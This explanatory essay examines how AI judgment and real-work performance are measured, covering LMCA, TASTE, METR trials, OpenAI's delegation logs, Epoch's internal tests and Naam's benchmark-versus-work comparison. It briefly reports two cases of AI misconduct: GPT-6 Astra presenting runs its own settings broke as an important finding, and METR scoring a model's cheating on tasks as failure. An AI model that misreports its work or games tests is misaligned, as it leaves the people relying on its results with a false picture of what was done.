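Three experts scored critiques of an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. In the argument, Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. The experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave almost full marks to another critique, which found the hidden "ought" in the second premise.

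The team measures the distance between two sets of ratings as

$$L = 0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{irrelevance}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{focus}}|,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two raters. (If the expert finds a critique very unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count.) Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, where the main expert gave 0 for both. They agreed on everything else except the overall score, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

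Emery Cooper rated almost every critique, and three colleagues rated some of the same ones. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model in the paper, were further from Cooper's than any colleague's were.

| Second expert | Critiques in common | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

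An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so LMCA's current 2,140 ratings would take roughly 180 to 540 hours. Discussion takes more time. Four to six experts rated a sample of about 50 critiques separately and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them in meetings. Their first ratings were 0.08 to 0.13 from the group's final average, and their final ratings were 0.06 to 0.07 from it. Many of the large disagreements arose because two people had read the same text differently, and only three disagreements stayed large after discussion.

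An LMCA score shows how closely a model's judgments match those of a small group of people who work together. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Style could also help a model guess the ratings, because models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, while the team's long critiques were nearly always strong.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. One of them, ACCoRD, needs no expert opinion about the right answer because it checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Inconsistent answers are a sign of bad reasoning, but a model could pass this check without reasoning well, by answering 50% to both questions.

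Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index in August 2026, with 73.6 out of 100. Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the index. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the team estimates that an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, which makes up 60% of the index. The other two tests have a ceiling of about 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100).

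### Choosing the better of two

In a blind pairwise comparison, such as those in GDPval, an expert picks the better of two pieces of work without knowing who made them. This avoids the common problem of some people scoring more strictly than others. If one expert gives two designs 4 and 6 out of 10, and another gives them 7 and 9, they disagree about both scores but agree about which design is better.

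The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of designs. Twenty designs form 190 pairs, so at 15 minutes per pair, one expert would need about 48 hours to compare them all. Testers usually compare only some of the pairs and calculate a rating such as Elo from the results.

The method shows which work is better, but not whether any of it is good enough. Even if all 20 designs were useless, one would still come first. A buyer deciding whether to use the work also needs experts to rate it against a minimum standard.

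Hiding the author's name may not make a comparison blind. LMCA's raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a language model had. An expert who dislikes the way language models write may mark down good work, and one impressed by fluent writing may overlook its faults.

### Picking research proposals in TASTE

A third method uses experts' choices as an answer key, so testers can score new models without asking the experts again. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) applies this method to AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in response to a question researchers might want to investigate.

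For each question, four researchers scored three proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team estimated agreement by comparing one pair's preferences with the other's, so the estimate would not rise just because two partners had talked each other into the same opinion.

Agreement was 53% before discussion, slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and 68% after discussion for preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. The team kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

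The 77% agreement figure is probably a little low. The team drew one researcher's score at random for each proposal in a pair, so a strict researcher may have scored one and a lenient researcher the other. Agreement was 83% when the team used only researchers who had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had such researchers.

The filtering gives TASTE a more reliable answer key, but it also restricts the test to clear cases. TASTE therefore doesn't measure whether a model can choose well between two proposals that divide the experts, and those may be the choices a research group most needs help with.

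### What 77% and 60% mean

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs, while the researchers agreed on 77%. Guessing would give 50%.

If the labels are always right, those percentages are also the shares of correct choices. But the labels come from people who make mistakes. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every expert picks it with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

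$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77, \qquad q \approx 0.87.$$

If the model picks the better proposal with probability $m$, its agreement with one expert's label is

$$mq + (1-m)(1-q) = 0.60, \qquad m \approx 0.64.$$

| Judge | Agreement with labels | Correct if labels are perfect | Correct if labels err like experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Another expert | 77% | 77% | 87% |

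In the last column's scenario, a judge who was always right would agree with the labels only 87% of the time. A model that scored 80% would be a better judge than a single expert, and one that scored 95% would have to be repeating the experts' mistakes. If each label were the majority choice of three such experts, it would be right 95% of the time, but labeling would cost three times as much.

This calculation is valid only if the experts make independent mistakes. If they all favour a fashionable approach that doesn't work, they will agree but be wrong, and a model with better judgment will lose points for disagreeing with them. Carrying out both proposals would be a better check, but it would take far longer, and a good proposal can still fail through bad luck.

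The sample is also small. Fable 5's score of 60% is about 55 of the 92 pairs, and a model that guessed would get at least that many about 4% of the time. If 20 models guessed independently, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of them got 55 or more. The score shows fairly clearly that Fable 5 agreed with the labels less than the researchers did, but it's weak evidence that the model can do better than chance. The same proposal can also appear in up to ten pairs, so the results are less certain than they would be with 92 independent pairs.

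Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, or between about 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to say much about which model is better.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, used both a minimum standard and expert ratings. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Deciding what to measure is an important part of AI research, and no program can check whether anyone would learn something new from a proposed evaluation.

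METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But according to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR. A pass rate alone can therefore mislead, because a model can improve a lot while its pass rate stays at zero.

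A result of zero is worse if people often succeed at the same task. METR already has many evaluations and knows its own plans, so even a competent outsider might rarely suggest something it would use. If one in ten human designs were useful, a set of ten would contain no useful ones 35% of the time.

The other task was scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than humans in a direct comparison. The task was probably LMCA, which METR (2026) had used in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

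Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the results. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, partly because experts have to judge each new model's designs and their standards may change as they see better ones.

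### Following one long project

Some abilities appear only when an agent has to make many decisions over a long project. Testers can give the agent an open-ended goal, record everything it does and have experts study the record. For a report on AI risks in spring 2026, METR used eight such challenges, from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

METR found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. METR based these conclusions on the eight challenges as well as benchmarks and information from AI companies.

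In June, METR (2026) saw a similar contrast within one model, Claude Mythos 5. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, it generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

A final grade can hide an early bad decision. Suppose an agent has to design a lamp that imitates sunlight and decides early to maximise brightness. It might then choose components, run simulations and write its report without error, but produce a very bright lamp of the wrong colour. An expert who reads the record of its work can find the decision that spoiled the project, and a developer can test whether better instructions would have prevented it. METR has since used Sunlight, a task in which an agent does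 open-ended research and writes a report, to test Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026).

One successful project shows that an agent can do such work with that scaffold and that amount of help, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. With 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, and eight successes in eight independent projects would rule out only rates below 69%.

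A single failure shows one way the agent can go wrong, but not how often that happens. Luck also matters more when the outcome depends on other people. If an agent runs a shop for a month and makes a profit, its customers may have spent more than usual. Comparing it with a person running a similar shop at the same time would help, though two shops over one month would still be little evidence.

An expert may need days to read the record of a long project and check the result. If only one team writes an account of what happened, it's also hard to know how reliable the assessment is, because there is no agreement rate to report. Two experts could study the same project separately before comparing notes, as LMCA's raters do, but this would double the expert time needed.

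### Poor judgment or poor measurement?

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were among the best models on general agent benchmarks when Baig and colleagues tested them, but both scored near chance on TASTE. One explanation is that models' judgment lags behind their other abilities.

Results from LMCA support this explanation. Cooper and colleagues found that letting 2025 models reason before they rated a critique sometimes improved their ratings and sometimes made them worse, usually only slightly. Their best guess is that models learn to reason mainly on maths and code, and that this doesn't carry over to philosophical questions. METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", without making the same claim about other work.

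The other explanation is that the tests don't give models a fair chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. The commenter also thought that Fable 5 had used very few tokens and couldn't search the web, and doubted that either the people or the model could form a considered opinion under those conditions. If the commenter is right, *TASTE* compares first impressions, and more time might change both the labels and the model's score.

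How testers pair the proposals also seems to matter. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, according to Baig and colleagues. If the 74 pairs are part of the 92, Fable 5 got only about 4 of the other 18 right. That is well below chance, which suggests that the model misunderstood what the researchers valued rather than that it had no judgment.

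Neither explanation easily accounts for Opus 5, which had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index but was near chance on TASTE. Finding the flaw in a written argument may be a different skill from predicting which research project will succeed, in which case "judgment" is too broad a name for what these tests measure. TASTE may also be too small to detect Opus 5's ability, since each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

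LMCA is better evidence than TASTE of a real gap between people and models, because the people and the models rated the same critiques with the same rubric. But the human raters belonged to the team that built the dataset. They may have matched Cooper's ratings more closely than the models did partly because they knew what Cooper meant by a strength of 0.6. Outside philosophers who had only the rubric would be a fairer comparison for a model.

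The gap in judging arguments also seems to be shrinking. Cooper and colleagues report that scores on their index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and they loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027. Saying the same about research proposals would require a stronger test. Testers could give researchers and models several hours and web access for each pair of proposals. If the researchers then agreed more often while the models stayed near 60%, the more likely explanation would be that the models lack judgment.

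## Do benchmark results predict how agents perform in real work?

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks that its employees do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of the six met Epoch's standard for its staff, not even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Agents are harder to measure at work than on a benchmark, because nobody designed the tasks for testing and the people who use the agents affect the results. There are four main ways to measure them at work, each with its own bias.

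| Method | What it measures | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of delegated work | How often agents finish the tasks that staff give them | Staff choose what to delegate, and their choices change as agents improve |
| Controlled trials | How much faster people work with an agent | People who rely on agents may stay away or hold back tasks |
| Paid projects | How often a client would accept the agent's work | Only projects with a clear brief and a finished product fit |
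| An organisation's own tasks | Whether the work meets the standard for staff | There are few tasks, all from one workplace, and insiders judge them |

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) estimated how often coding agents finish a researcher's task without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
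| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covered January to July, had explained the company's approach. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that labels sessions, judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI later updated the method for the comparison of March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so some details may have changed.

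Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier labels 30% of tasks as uncertain, and agents succeeded in 46% of the rest. The success rate for all tasks could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Requiring agents to finish without anyone stepping in is also a strict condition. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, so agents succeeded more than twice as often when those tasks were counted as they did alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, wrote that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but OpenAI reported that they complete 25% without help. The other 75% would include any task that an agent finished after one correction from a researcher.

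That 25% is for code that runs finished models and serves them to users. OpenAI estimated 79% for monitoring training runs. Both figures cover 1 August to 18 October, and the gap between these two kinds of work is larger than the improvement over seven months on tasks of two to four hours.

In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were finishing about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both can be true, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI didn't say that the intern usually succeeds.

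### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due to better models alone. For example, researchers could start delegating a different mix of clear and unclear tasks, even if all the tasks were the same length.

| | Success on clear tasks | Success on unclear tasks | Share of clear tasks | Overall success |
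|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60% | 10% | 26% | 23% |
| Same agent, easier mix | 60% | 10% | 72% | 46% |
| Better agent, harder mix | 80% | 30% | 32% | 46% |

In the second row, the agent hasn't changed, but its success rate doubles because researchers have learned which tasks it can handle. In the third row, the agent has improved by 20 points on both kinds of task, but the overall rate stays at 46% because researchers now trust it with harder work.

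There are signs that the mix of work at OpenAI has changed in ways that would both raise and lower agents' average success rate. In the September report, OpenAI found that agents' output had grown in every category of work since January, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. Monitoring has a 79% success rate, so more of it would raise the average. But researchers were also delegating more high-level and long tasks, which would lower it. Comparing tasks of similar length removes the part of this decrease that comes from longer tasks, but not the part that comes from harder tasks of the same length.

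The logs also exclude the work that researchers kept for themselves. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote. If researchers hold back the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, the agent's success rate on all their work would be lower than its rate in the logs.

### METR's trials with developers

A controlled trial can avoid this problem by assigning tasks at random. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

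The models in that trial are now far out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a good reason to be careful with surveys. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The survey measures how much researchers value agents, which may not match how much time the agents save.

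In February 2026, METR reported that newer models did seem to speed developers up meaningfully in a follow-up study, but it no longer considered the study's design reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the measured one.

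For example, suppose every task takes an hour by hand. AI cuts half of the tasks to 20 minutes and makes no difference to the rest, so the average falls from 60 minutes to 40. If developers keep four out of five of the tasks that AI helps with out of the trial, the average in the trial is about 53 minutes, and the measured saving is 11% instead of 33%.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose someone works on three one-hour tasks in parallel and finishes them all after 90 minutes. Each task took 50% longer from start to finish, but the person did twice as much work per hour.

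METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to go back to working without AI. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

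The pilot counted only active time, so it excluded time spent waiting for an agent. This measure suits people who do other work while they wait. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI. If Opus 4.6 itself saves time, a speed-up of 1.8 over Opus 4.6 would be a larger speed-up over working by hand.

### Epoch's own work and freelance projects

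Before its November test, Epoch ran one in October, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises. The tasks came from Epoch's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and required models to gather context and use tools. Epoch graded the results with the rubric it would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%.

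Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. A rubric score can be much higher than the share of usable work, because one serious fault makes a result unusable. If an agent had a 65% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The code may have worked as written, so it could easily have passed a software test. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but made a cluttered graph where a human designer made a simple one.

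Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once agents can do them keeps the test hard but makes progress look slower. If the average covers five equally weighted tasks, adding the charting task back with a score of 100% would raise the leaders' average from 65% to 71%.

The test's main weakness is that it covers only one research organisation, which has its own taste in graphics, and members of that organisation judge the work. But they know what the work is for, while an outsider with a generic rubric might have given the cluttered graph full marks for completeness.

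The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a wider range of paid work. It uses 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In a comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, a reader quotes early results for agents from 2025. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects (about six) to that standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7% (about four). Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or had unusable files.

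These results are too old to show what current agents can do, and a gap of two projects is too small to rank the agents. They do show how much the standard matters, because Claude Opus 4.1, another 2025 model, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals in GDPval. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since a freelance project can take days and may involve video, 3D models or several kinds of file.

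### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. Naam compares METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and from Google, which published its data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. METR hadn't measured the horizons in the comparison, so Naam uses figures projected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

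At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence, gives ratios of 111 and 114. For the best model available on 1 September, the projection is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

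Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade, whereas real work is messy. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

As a rough check, we can plot the published success rates at each band's geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through the two points. This gives the following horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
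|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and the 80% horizon barely grew. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time on its own tasks is 3.6 months. The slow growth is therefore largely specific to the 80% horizon. OpenAI's agents made larger relative gains on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and limited growth in the 80% horizon.

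This calculation is fragile because it uses only two points per month, and the 80% horizons are far below two hours, where the data start. It is also affected by the change in method and task mix. Still, it suggests that the dispute is more about how reliable agents are on short tasks than about whether they are improving.

### Did anyone measure the longer horizon?

The benchmark horizons in Naam's ratios were projected from an index, not measured. Projecting an 80% horizon this way combines the error in the index with the error in converting it to a horizon. METR considered even 50% horizon estimates unreliable above 16 hours with the suite it used until the autumn.

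A different projection gives a smaller gap. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, at a little over an hour. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about four hours by September, not 26.7. Four hours is still 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

METR's 80% horizons are themselves uncertain. Moss argues that they are about ten times too long. If Naam's projections have the same error, the ratio of 33 falls to about 3, and most of the gap comes from METR's curve rather than from any difference between tests and work. But METR notes that another reasonable curve could double the 80% horizon, which would raise the ratio to about 66.

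### Tasks that nobody could finish

Naam lists readers' objections, including that some real tasks are impossible. METR checks that its tasks have a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. A few such tasks are enough to sharply shorten an agent's 80% horizon. The table shows the effect on an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6 when some tasks of every length are impossible.

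| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 h | 97 min |
| 10% | 6.2 h | 43 min |
| 19% | 4.6 h | 3 min |
| 20% or more | Shorter still | None |

If 19% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is 32 times shorter, which would explain nearly all of Naam's gap for OpenAI. The 50% horizon, however, falls by less than half. So if impossible tasks were the main cause of the gap, benchmarks and internal data should roughly agree on the 50% horizon.

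Benchmark results don't seem to predict how agents perform in real work. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, about five times the 2 hours and 13 minutes calculated above. By October, OpenAI's researchers also had newer models than Sol. With the same slope, impossible tasks would have to make up about 38% of delegated tasks to explain a fivefold gap at 50%. Agents could then succeed at most 62% of the time at any task length, but Naam found that they reach 80% on short tasks. Impossible tasks could still explain more of the gap if they are rare among short tasks and common among long ones, which is plausible.

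Interventions are harder to interpret when the task is unclear. A good employee asks what a vague request means, but if an agent does the same, OpenAI's measure would presumably count the person's reply as an intervention. Needing that reply is a real failure for a company that wants to leave agents alone overnight, but answering takes only a minute if staff are at their desks.

### Whose hours, and whose verdict?

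METR measures task length by the time a skilled person who is new to the project needs. If OpenAI's estimates are instead for a researcher who already knows the code, they would be shorter for the same task. If such a researcher works four times as fast, OpenAI's 12 minutes would be 48 minutes on METR's scale, and the ratio would fall from 33 to about 8. That part of the gap would come from how task length is measured, not from how well the agents work.

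Agents, like people, also need context. A METR task comes with everything needed to solve it, but an agent at OpenAI may need to know why a team abandoned an earlier approach or which of two similar datasets is the right one. A small budget probably doesn't explain the agents' short time horizons at OpenAI, since EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October at list prices.

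METR and OpenAI also grade work differently. METR mostly grades with programs, and in a METR study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed such tests. OpenAI's classifier checks for a real outcome, so it may fail work that a test would pass. It may also miss faults that a researcher finds weeks later. Stricter grading and missing context are both part of what Naam means by messy work. If they explain the gap, he is right that benchmarks overstate what agents can do on their own.

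### Is Anthropic different?

Naam's data come from two companies, and he also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself, as The Rundown AI notes. OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks that succeeded, so we can't use the two numbers to tell which company's agents are better.

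METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) in Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes Anthropic's redaction of much of the evidence as a sign that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

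Even if METR is right, the speed-up doesn't refute Naam, because agents with a short 80% horizon can save a lot of time when people check their work. Suppose a researcher delegates three-hour tasks, spends half an hour describing each one and checking the result, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. The average saving is 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.88 hours per task, even though the agent fails more than half the time. The saving would disappear if the researcher often missed the failures. Researchers in OpenAI's interviews complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop", yet by October the average researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day.

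### Data that would decide it

One experiment could test most of these explanations. OpenAI or Google could draw a random sample of tasks that its researchers delegated, restore the files as they were at the time, and have staff from other teams attempt them. That would replace the estimated times with measured ones and show how many of the tasks people also can't finish. One agent would attempt both these tasks and METR's, with the same scaffold and budget. Reviewers who didn't know who had done the work would grade both sets.

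A sample of 100 one-hour tasks would be enough. If OpenAI's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, one 33 times as long is 6.6 hours. An agent with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours and a slope of 0.6 would pass about 95% of one-hour tasks, while the curve through OpenAI's October figures predicts 63%. With 100 tasks, chance would move the result by only about five points.

Running an older model on the same sample would show how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from better agents and how much from a change in what people delegate. To learn about work that researchers keep for themselves, a company would also have to give agents some randomly chosen tasks, whether or not anyone expected the agents to succeed. Anthropic could show whether its gap is as large by publishing success rates by task length, as OpenAI has done.
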